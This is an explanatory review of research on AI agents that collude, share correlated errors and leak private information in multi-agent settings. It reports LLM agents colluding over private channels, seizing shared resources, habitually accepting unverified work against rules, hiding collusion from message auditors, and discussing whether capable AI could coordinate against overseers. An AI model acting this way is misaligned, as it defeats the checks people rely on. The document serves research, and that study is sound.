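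In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019), Fernando Luco studied a Chilean rule that made petrol stations post their prices on a public website. The rule took effect in different areas at different times, so the areas could be compared. Margins rose by roughly a tenth on average, with the largest increases where drivers seldom looked up prices and the smallest, or none, where they did so often.

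In Overgaard and Møllgaard's theory, informing customers can make collusion either harder or easier. When customers can compare prices easily, a firm that undercuts wins more business, which raises D and tempts it to cheat. But competition after a collapse is also fiercer, which lowers N and makes cheating more dangerous. The salt tender doesn't have this ambiguity because the buyer already sees every bid, so publishing the bids informs only the suppliers.

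### Laboratory markets with and without chat

Records from real markets seldom show what firms said to one another, but experimenters can compare groups that are able to chat with groups that are not. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann, 2012) made this comparison in markets of two, four, six and eight sellers. Chat raised profits in markets of every size. It raised them most in medium-sized markets, because pairs often colluded without chat and large groups struggled to collude even with it. Sellers used the chat to coordinate prices and to settle disputes after one of them had undercut the others.

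When Fonseca and Normann switched the chat off, groups that had used it continued to collude successfully. They no longer needed to agree on anything, and each seller could check the others from their prices. Closing a channel after a cartel has formed may therefore not stop the collusion.

Limiting what sellers can say to each other can make collusion harder. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared free written chat with a format in which sellers could only announce prices. When sellers were unequal, announcements raised prices, but there was little sign of coordination. With free chat, sellers coordinated on high prices in every type of market. Chat made the most difference when there were more sellers and when they were unequal, presumably because equal sellers can all charge the same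 price, while unequal sellers have to negotiate how to divide the gains.

### Language-model agents with and without messages

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with language models in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Their agents traded in a market where both buyers and sellers post prices, and each agent could save one memory per round. Sellers running on GPT-4.1 colluded more when they could message one another than when they could not. The sellers also colluded sooner and more strongly under pressure to make more profit.

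In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion within teams of agents that were supposed to share a goal. The agents divided up software jobs, scheduled meetings, or moved patients and supplies between hospital departments, and could all talk on a common channel. In the main experiment, two agents also received a private channel, with no suggestion that they use it against the others.

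To measure the effect, Nakamura and colleagues calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. A pair has an advantage if its members have less regret on average than the rest of the team. The private channel increased this advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested. When the pair was instructed to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15.

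The result without instructions is weak evidence that private channels matter. If they made no difference, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a rise in measured advantage about a third of the time by chance, while 15 or more would do so about 1% of the time. A language model also graded the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Its scores rose by at least one point for only two of the 19 models without instructions, compared with 15 with them.

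Some of the private messages were harmless. In one, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that the partner choose another to avoid duplicates. Two agents with an extra channel can coordinate better because they can exchange more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy. The experiment provides good evidence that agents will use a private channel to collude when their instructions favour it, but much weaker evidence that the channel alone is enough.

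Agents told to collude did not always succeed. In the hospital task, coalitions usually succeeded if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, while coalitions of ordinary departments had too few actions available to achieve much. Some agents discussed plans to collude in their messages but then acted normally, so an auditor who read only the messages would wrongly accuse them. The auditor would also miss agents that gained at the team's expense while their messages looked innocent.

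In another set of simulations, agents formed coalitions without being asked to. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents queue for computing time, some of it cheap. In four of six trials, several agents worked together to take the cheap hours and left none for the others. Warning agents not to collude often failed when colluding still benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. Six trials are enough to show that such coalitions can form, but too few to estimate reliably how often they would.

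### Collusion that outlasts its incentive

Fonseca and Normann's sellers kept colluding after their chat had ended. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether language-model agents also keep colluding after their reason for it has gone. Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange messages about it and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete record of the other's checks. These records are at least 2,000 characters long, but a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, which usually gives them an incentive to accept. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept despite the rules.

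Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions, so each pair is compared with itself. Cahyono used three models, with 15 saved histories for each. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Condition after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
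| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping both memories reduced collusion to the level of pairs that had never received a reward. The reward was needed to start collusion, but memory was then enough to sustain it, and often only part of the memory was needed. Deleting the past conversation ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents, roughly halved it between Gemini agents and left it unchanged between DeepSeek agents. Fining agents 10 points for each unverified acceptance had no reliable effect. When an audit message also named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, while the other two models' rates stayed above 80%.

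Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model. With the reward off, the fresh copy never accepted unverified work, so the pair stopped colluding, though the original agent still accepted it in 56–99% of its verdicts. With the reward on, collusion usually returned, and for two of the three models it returned faster than it arose between two fresh agents.

"Collusion" is a slightly inexact term here, because an agent persists even when its partner refuses to cooperate. The behavior looks more like a bad habit that each agent had learned than an agreement between the two, and GPT-6-Luna agents never made an explicit agreement. An operator would face much the same problem either way, since replacing one agent leaves the habit in the other.

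The most effective remedy was to allow longer messages. When Cahyono lifted the character limit and gave one agent faulty work, the other received the complete record and accepted the work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. Under the original limit, the agents could not both follow the rules and earn the reward. Restricting messages to less than the task requires can therefore give agents a reason to collude against the person who set the restriction.

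### Collusion without messages

Pricing programs provide the main evidence that agents can collude without messaging one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which Q-learning programs set the prices. Such programs learn by trial and error which action yields the highest reward in each situation. The programs in the study saw only past prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, two programs typically reached 70–90%. In the standard set-up, the average fell from 85% with two programs to 56% with four.

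High prices alone do not prove collusion, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperation without communicating.

This result may not fully carry over to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, mostly against a single unchanging type of opponent. Later work that Cahyono reviews found that their collusion broke down when they met a rival they had not trained with. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices in such simulations can result from programs that stop exploring too early to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers would pay the same inflated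 price whether the programs had colluded or failed to learn, but more exploration could fix a failure to learn.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied pricing software outside the laboratory, at German petrol stations. They identified likely adopters from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations altered their prices. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% when both had adopted the software and did not rise when only one had. Stations without a nearby competitor saw no increase. The pattern is easier to explain if the software weakens competition than if it only predicts demand better. The increase took about a year to appear, perhaps because the programs needed time to learn. The evidence is limited because Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software and could not see how it worked.

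Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices over several hundred rounds. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which repeats the set-up, each agent sees the market's history and passes its own plans and insights on to its next round, but cannot contact the other agent. Prices settled well above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless differences in the instructions changed how far above, and the agents' notes suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Cahyono had to abandon a pilot of this duopoly with GPT-6-Luna because fresh agents did not price competitively, so there was no competitive starting point from which to measure how long collusion lasted.

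These agents also respond to the conditions that the theory identifies. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo et al., 2026), agents instructed to value future profits charged more than agents instructed to care only about the present, and prices rose steadily with the discount factor in the instructions. With three patient sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, compared with 11% for four and 3% for five.

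So messages are not necessary for collusion, at least among a few similar sellers. But all these sellers could see one another's prices, which also carry information. German stations must report each price change to a public database, which passes it on within minutes. The evidence therefore does not show that agents can collude when they learn nothing about one another. Messages add the ability to agree on complicated terms and to include more sellers with unequal positions.

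### Whether many diverse agents are harder to unite

Eric Drexler's *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) extends the argument beyond markets. Drexler wants people to use very capable AI systems to check one another's work, for example by having some propose plans and others look for flaws. A common objection is that such systems would collude against their users. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and would then act much like a single agent however carefully people played them off against each other.

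Drexler replies that whether systems manage to collude depends on circumstances, many of which the people who set up the systems control. These people can use many systems with different abilities, knowledge and tasks, limit what the systems exchange, and keep them from building up a long shared history. They can also reward a system for exposing a flaw that others have passed over. A conspiracy then has to include every system that could expose it, and its members have to find one another without being able to communicate freely.

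Much of this agrees with the economics. More members raise the threshold for collusion, differences between members make terms harder to agree on, and without a shared history nobody can punish past behaviour. Keppo and colleagues also found that collusion failed completely when they paired language-model agents with Q-learning programs. Prices stayed near the competitive level because the Q-learning programs could not interpret the pricing patterns that the language models used to try to establish cooperation.

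The evidence is less encouraging for mixing different language models, a kind of diversity that developers can easily get. Cahyono placed fresh agents of a different model next to agents that had already colluded, with the reward still in place, and collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Agrawal and colleagues found that groups of sellers running on two different models were not always less prone to collude than groups running on one. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion persisted between larger and smaller models. These models learned from much of the same human text, including a good deal about cartels and price wars, so they may share enough expectations to coordinate even when they have different makers.

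Neither set of results settles the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky. Today's agents cannot reason reliably about one another's code, so Yudkowsky's mechanism remains untested. Drexler's proposal combines diversity with separate roles, short histories and rewards for exposing others, but most of these experiments gave agents identical roles, let them meet repeatedly and rewarded them for colluding.

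Identical agents may not need to observe each other to coordinate. Cahyono cites research in which models that could not communicate converged on the same choice more often when they came from the same family than when they were unrelated. If three salt suppliers' agents run on one model, each might separately conclude that supplier A should take the north because A comes first in the alphabet. The city could then receive three bids that follow the same division of territory, even if it blocked messages between the agents and kept every bid secret.

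## How exchange spreads and correlates errors

If the three suppliers' agents all wrongly forecast a mild winter, the reason may be that they run on the same model, or that two of them adopted the third's forecast. Keeping agents apart stops errors from spreading between them but doesn't correct errors they already share.

Researchers can tell these causes apart by asking the agents the same questions separately, then letting some agents confer while a comparison group reconsiders without conferring. Any correlation in the separate answers comes from the agents' shared origin, such as common training data, or from questions that are hard for everyone. Any correlation that conferring adds beyond what appears in the comparison group comes from exchange. The comparison group is needed because reconsidering can change the agents' answers even when they don't confer.

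### How many independent agents a group is worth

Suppose three suppliers' agents each forecast how much salt the city needs on an icy day, and each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of 20/√3, or about 11.5 tonnes. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, that figure is 18.6 tonnes, so averaging the three forecasts is only slightly more accurate than using one.

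In general, the average of N forecasts with variance σ² and pairwise error correlation ρ has a variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents, which is how many fully independent agents would be as reliable as the group:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The three salt forecasts are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent forecasts. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand agents are worth no more than 1.25 independent ones.

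The formula comes from survey statistics and assumes that the agents' errors are all the same size and that every pair of errors is equally correlated. It is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. It also doesn't account for bias that all the agents share. If every agent's forecasts are ten tonnes too low on average, combining them doesn't remove that error, even if the remaining errors are independent.

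### Errors that agents share without contact

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. The models answered separately, so the comparison measures the effect of shared origin rather than of exchange. On the first leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choice. On the second, whose questions have four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that errors become more alike as models improve.

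Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would tempt any reader, since the random baseline treats all wrong options as equally attractive. The effect is the same for anyone who relies on the models' agreement. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated.

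Agreement on wrong answers is a different quantity from ρ, so it can't go into the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven families separately judged how one sentence related to another, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The mean correlation of errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

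Question difficulty explains little of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves only the effect of difficulty, the mean correlation fell to 0.06. A more serious doubt is that people disagreed about many of the items, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about 2 on a separate task where the judges chose the better of two responses.

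Errors are even more strongly correlated between copies of the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked models two-option questions about common misconceptions. When the models answered alone, copies of the same model had a mean error correlation of 0.679, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.396, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. The choice of questions probably inflates both correlations, because the models learned from text that contains the same misconceptions.

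Begin and colleagues also had ten agents bet on the answers in a small market, where each trader saw the price that earlier traders had left. The market's accuracy therefore reflects exchange as well as shared origin. They write that the market failed to match a single agent, with 67.6% of answers correct against 70.2%. But that gap of 2.6 points is well within the market's error margin of 5.2 points, and other ten-agent runs in the same work scored 68.0% and 70.4%. Markets of between 5 and 40 agents all scored between 66% and 70%. Extra copies brought no detectable benefit, but the data do not show that they did harm.

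Much of the correlation seems to arise late in training, when developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. In one family of open models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.465 to 0.746. It also raised each copy's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so doing less of this training would be a poor way to make copies more independent. Three independent agents with an accuracy of 67.9% would reach only about 76% by majority vote, which is less than a single copy achieves after this step.

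In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at about 1.3, though the formula gives 1.2. Both figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). Two forecasters who always say 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they arrived at that number for unrelated reasons. Some of the 0.77 reflects that nobody knew what would happen.

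Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts. They also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, no clear influence of the models remained. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them. The result leaves open whether such errors spread to people with less expertise.

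If developers could tell in advance which models fail together, they would not need a large set of questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this from how models write. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' texts together. The saving is larger when the texts share more patterns. They removed the part of the result that came only from using the same characters. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate sets of questions, adjusting for wrong options that every model tends to choose.

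Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns failed together less often. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. How much the texts differed in meaning had almost no effect. Across the ten sets, the rank correlation between difference in patterns and joint failure was −0.216 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. This relationship is weak. It accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation and could be distinguished from zero on only four of the ten sets. The method might help someone choose between two candidate models, but it can't show that any pair is independent.

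### Copying earlier answers

Exchange can add to these shared errors in several ways, and the simplest is copying. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) showed that a line of sensible agents can all settle on a wrong answer that only the first two had evidence for. Suppose agents say in turn whether the winter will be mild or severe. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and hears the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them.

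The first agent follows its own evidence. The second does too, even when its evidence contradicts the first answer and leaves the evidence evenly split. If both say "mild", a third agent whose evidence indicates a severe winter counts two against one and also says "mild". Every later agent is in the same position, so its answer reveals nothing about its own evidence. This is called an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

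The first two agents are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and disagree the remaining 42%. The chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 9/(49 + 9), or about 15.5%. In the original model, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin, which raises the figure to about 25% because answers then reveal less. A majority vote of eleven independent agents with the same evidence would be wrong about 7.8% of the time.

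Copying is still the right choice for each agent, because an agent that joins a cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if it relied on its own evidence. An operator who rewards each agent for its own accuracy would therefore encourage cascades. But the group loses the evidence that later agents keep to themselves. A line of a thousand agents is wrong as often as a line of twenty, and only slightly less often than a majority vote of five independent agents.

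### Counting one piece of evidence several times

Multiplying the agents' odds counted the shared machine inspection three times, and the same can happen when agents repeat one another's forecasts. Suppose A's agent has evidence that puts the odds of a mild winter at 3 to 1, and the agents of B and C adopt its forecast. A buying agent that treats the three reports as independent gets odds of 27 to 1, a probability of 96% instead of 75%. It can't correct for the repetition, as it could for an inspection it knew was shared, because three independent forecasts would look the same.

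Repetition can also mislead the original source. If A's agent later hears C's forecast and doesn't recognise it as its own, it may become more certain because of evidence it supplied itself.

The same thing happens in the model of debate in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), where agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. An agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers, and each time the agent sees an answer, it adds one unit to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, with 6 on the right answer, and sees five answers that each have a 60% chance of being right. On average it adds 3 units to the right answer and 2 to the others, so the right answer then has 9 of the 15 units, which is still 60%.

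Expected belief in the right answer therefore stays constant (it is a martingale), and Choi and colleagues conclude that debate alone does not improve accuracy on average. But the total weight keeps growing, although the group has received no new evidence. After two rounds, 12 of the agent's 20 units of weight are on the answer it favors, and a new answer that contradicts this one moves the agent's belief by about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 5 at the start. The conclusion about accuracy assumes that right answers persuade no better than wrong ones, which experiments have to test.

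### Distortion in relay

When agents pass on a text instead of an answer, each step can add errors. Hammond and colleagues describe a small experiment in which a language model rewrote 100 news articles eight times in different styles. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that GPT-3.5 answered the same ten questions about each version and GPT-4 checked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

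A steady loss of about 6% of the surviving facts at each step would produce such a fall, so a chain can lose many facts even if each agent is fairly reliable by itself. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable and probably lose less. The instructions to change the style also encouraged alterations that an ordinary summary might avoid. In Ao and colleagues' more recent relay chains, most of the loss came at the first handover.

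Relaying information also correlates agents' errors when several of them rely on the same version from late in the chain. If the buying agent and two suppliers all read a weather report that has passed through five other agents, they'll share every mistake it picked up on the way. Comparing their answers wouldn't reveal those mistakes, but checking any of them against the original report would.

### What people do with one another's estimates

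Two well-known experiments with people seem to give conflicting results on whether exchange harms a group's judgement. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as Swiss crime figures several times. Only some students saw the others' estimates between rounds. Their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. The students who didn't see others' estimates also revised their own, so the convergence can be attributed to exchange.

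Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, arranged people in networks and found that exchanging estimates can make the group's average more accurate when everyone has equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with worse estimates revising them more. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people say 100, 110 and 150, which averages 120. If each moves halfway to the average, the estimates become 110, 115 and 135, which are closer together but still average 120. If only the person who said 150 moves halfway, the average falls to 115.

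In both experiments, exchange reduced the spread of estimates, so the disagreement is about how it affects the accuracy of the average. The average becomes more accurate if the people who are wrong revise their estimates more than those who are right. It is less clear whether language models do this.

### Debates between language models

Choi and colleagues measured the effect of exchange by comparing a debate among five copies of a model with a majority vote on their first answers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across seven question sets, for the version of the debate in which every agent sees all the others' answers.

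| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting accounts for most of a group's gain over one agent, and longer debates did worse than short ones. There is weaker evidence that debate is worse than voting. For the Qwen model, the difference comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. The two methods were practically equal on the other six sets. For the Llama model, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic set is excluded.

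In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) made the same comparison for groups of three agents drawn from three models of different strength. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups. None of these falls is more than about twice its standard error, so the evidence is mainly that all ten were in the same direction. On school mathematics, six groups improved and four got worse. The clearest harm was on general-knowledge questions, where the accuracy of a group of one stronger and two weaker models fell from 40% to 28%.

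Neither comparison lets the agents that don't debate reconsider their answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, with three copies of each either debating or separately reconsidering their own answers for the same number of rounds. After three rounds, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two models, with no clear gain for the third. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reconsideration, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

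Batra and colleagues continued for twelve rounds on some of the questions. Where the agents had disagreed at first, the three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent agents, compared with 1.70–2.10 for those that worked alone. Exchange caused the drop from about 2 to about 1. The remaining gap between 2 and 3 is a poor measure of the effect of shared origin, because these questions were, by definition, ones where the copies differed more than usual.

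When two of the three agents initially agreed against the third and the debate ended unanimously, the group adopted the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Many agents also appeared to decide before they reasoned. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read the others' messages and forced them to answer. Among agents that later changed their answers, the forced answer already matched the final one in 49–65% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13–35% for agents that had read no messages. An explanation that an agent writes after reading its peers' messages is therefore weak evidence that it has checked their argument.

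Other experiments found that correct agents give way. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that in one debate among three copies of a small model, the correct agent yielded to wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases where the agents had initially disagreed. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the agents usually agreed from the start. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debates among ten copies of a model with copies correcting their own answers separately. In the debates, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, the highest rate among the models tested. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others.

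Agents that exchange messages can converge for other reasons, as a control experiment in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows. Seven judges from seven providers decided whether pieces of code were correct, then saw one another's verdicts and reasons and decided again. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The increase in unanimity was 79.6% as large when the judges reconsidered without seeing any messages, and 91.5% as large when they saw the real verdicts without the reasons.

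Exchange caused only about a fifth of the convergence in Shu's experiment, but most of it in the twelve-round debates of Batra and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. A verdict on code has only two possible values, and Shu could follow only the 291 of 600 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. These pieces were easier than the rest, so judges that reconsidered them on their own may have reached the same obvious verdict.

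Whatever its cause, the convergence removed useful information. Before the debate, at least one judge dissented in about two-thirds of the cases the panel got wrong, but after three rounds every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a few tests on the code. This corrected 8 of 2,037 decisions before the debate and none after it. The first number is small because one vote can change the verdict only when the panel is split four to three.

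### When a larger group splits

Exchange does not always produce agreement. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment at NTT Research in which each agent saw a different part of a hidden flag and the group had to name the country. Accuracy rose as the group grew to 16 agents, then fell as it grew to 128. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 split between two answers. The researchers call this polarisation, meaning that no answer has a strong consensus and at least two each keep 25% or more of the agents.

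More agents saw more of the flag, so an ideal decision maker with all their evidence could not have done worse with 64 agents than with 16. The decline must therefore come from how the agents exchanged and used what they saw. Agents in the same camp probably reinforced one another, which would make their errors highly correlated even though the group as a whole disagreed. Someone who asked a few agents from one camp would see complete agreement.

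The number 16 is specific to one artificial task. The account is the company's own, and the underlying paper is still under review. But the result does show that a split can arise even when all the agents have the same goal and none is trying to mislead the others.

### When exchange improves accuracy

A strong correlation between errors after exchange can be a sign of success. Suppose the three salt forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, rest on independent evidence, and the agents share that evidence. Each agent can then average all three forecasts, which lowers its standard deviation to 11.5 tonnes and makes the three errors identical. The effective number of forecasts has fallen from three to one, but any one agent now gives the city the accuracy that previously required all three.

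If B and C had copied A's forecast, the effective number would also be one, but every forecast would still have an error of 20. The effective number measures how much the agents' agreement adds to a single answer, but not how good that answer is. The city needs to know both, and in either case it should not treat the second and third answers as confirmation.

Passing on evidence instead of conclusions also prevents cascades. If every agent in the line reported what it had observed, the eleventh could weigh all eleven observations and would be wrong about 7.8% of the time instead of 15.5%. Evidence also makes double counting easier to notice, since two agents that mention the same weather bulletin clearly share a source, while two that only say "mild" might not. Chun and Ahmed's finding that removing answers from messages often raised accuracy is consistent with this. But agents can still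 mislead one another when their messages leave out the answers. In one of the models that Batra and colleagues tested, other agents' reasoning accounted for 69% of their influence and their bare answers for the rest.

When all the agents have the same evidence, exchange can help only if correct arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones, which is sometimes the case. When Begin and colleagues had nine honest copies of a model debate with one copy that argued for the wrong answer, the group was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, and the error margins barely overlap. With one honest copy and nine dishonest ones, accuracy fell to 44.0%, so good arguments did not overcome the dishonest majority. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that debate helps most when the agents differ, when they base criticism on explicit steps or facts,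 and when the judge rewards claims it can verify.

Agents with different evidence have more to gain from sharing it, as the hidden-profile tests showed, but an agent still has to combine it. In the flag experiment that Shaw describes, the best-performing group had GPT-4o agents report what they saw to a GPT-5.4 manager. The same arrangement did much worse with GPT-4o as the manager.

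## What messages reveal, and finding the smallest message that serves the task

Sharing evidence instead of conclusions can make a group more accurate, but it also reveals more about the sender. Supplier B's agent could send the city B's complete stock records to prove that B can fill the city's order. The city would then also learn who B's other customers are, when B's stocks run low and perhaps how badly B needs the business, even though the city's decision may depend on a single line of those records.

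### How messages give facts away

B's agent disclosed a fact directly when it mentioned that B had promised 600 tonnes to the airport. Forms with loosely defined fields make such disclosures easier. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) studies what agents enter when they use outside services such as hotel booking. It cites a count of 2,344 service specifications, 36.9% of which had at least one free-text field such as "notes" or "context". An agent can put anything it knows into such a field and the request still goes through.

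Agents can also reveal facts they never state. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, describe an agent that schedules a meeting and knows why its user is unavailable at certain times. If the agent shares all of the user's free and busy hours, the recipient may infer the reason, even if the agent has removed words such as "medical".

Agents can leak more personal information as a conversation goes on. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) ran 4,410 conversations between two agents. One agent knew about 147 personal facts about an invented person and had to deal with another agent representing, for example, that person's landlord. The share of inappropriate facts that the first agent disclosed increased by up to three times when the conversation lengthened from one turn to six. Models that shared more of the facts the task needed also leaked more inappropriate ones. One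 small Qwen3 model disclosed 45.6% of the necessary facts and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 24.5% and 0.8% for a small Llama model. None of the seven models shared a high proportion of the necessary facts while leaking little, but all were small or medium-sized open models, so stronger ones may do better.

Current commercial models leak protected information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks involving email, calendars and documents, and checked whether protected facts reached outsiders. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points,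 so one run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent won't leak. The agents leaked credit-card information in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. They seem to recognise sensitive-looking facts more reliably than they consider who will read what they send.

When several agents work on one job, the messages between them can reveal more than the final output. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. They ran 1,000 invented tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business on five models from 2024, with one agent coordinating and another doing the work. The final output leaked private information in 27.2% of runs, and the messages between the agents did so in 68.8%. A single agent doing the same tasks leaked private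 information in 43.2% of its final outputs. Dividing the work therefore reduced leaks in the final output, but the messages between the agents leaked more often than the single agent's output had.

In 41.7% of all runs, the internal channels leaked but the output was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that an audit of outputs would miss 41.7% of violations, but this understates their result, since these runs make up about 60% of those with any leak. Searching for exact names and numbers would still miss many leaks, because 82% of those detected were paraphrases or similar disclosures of meaning.

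The harm this does depends on who can read the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary sharing between agents of the same organisation as leakage because someone may later read the logs or take control of one agent. The overall rate is also uncertain. A separate test without attackers found leaks in only 28–35% of internal messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main test, but the rate in that test was 69.3% without an attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. Still, internal messages leaked more than outputs for all five models.

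### When a disclosure is improper

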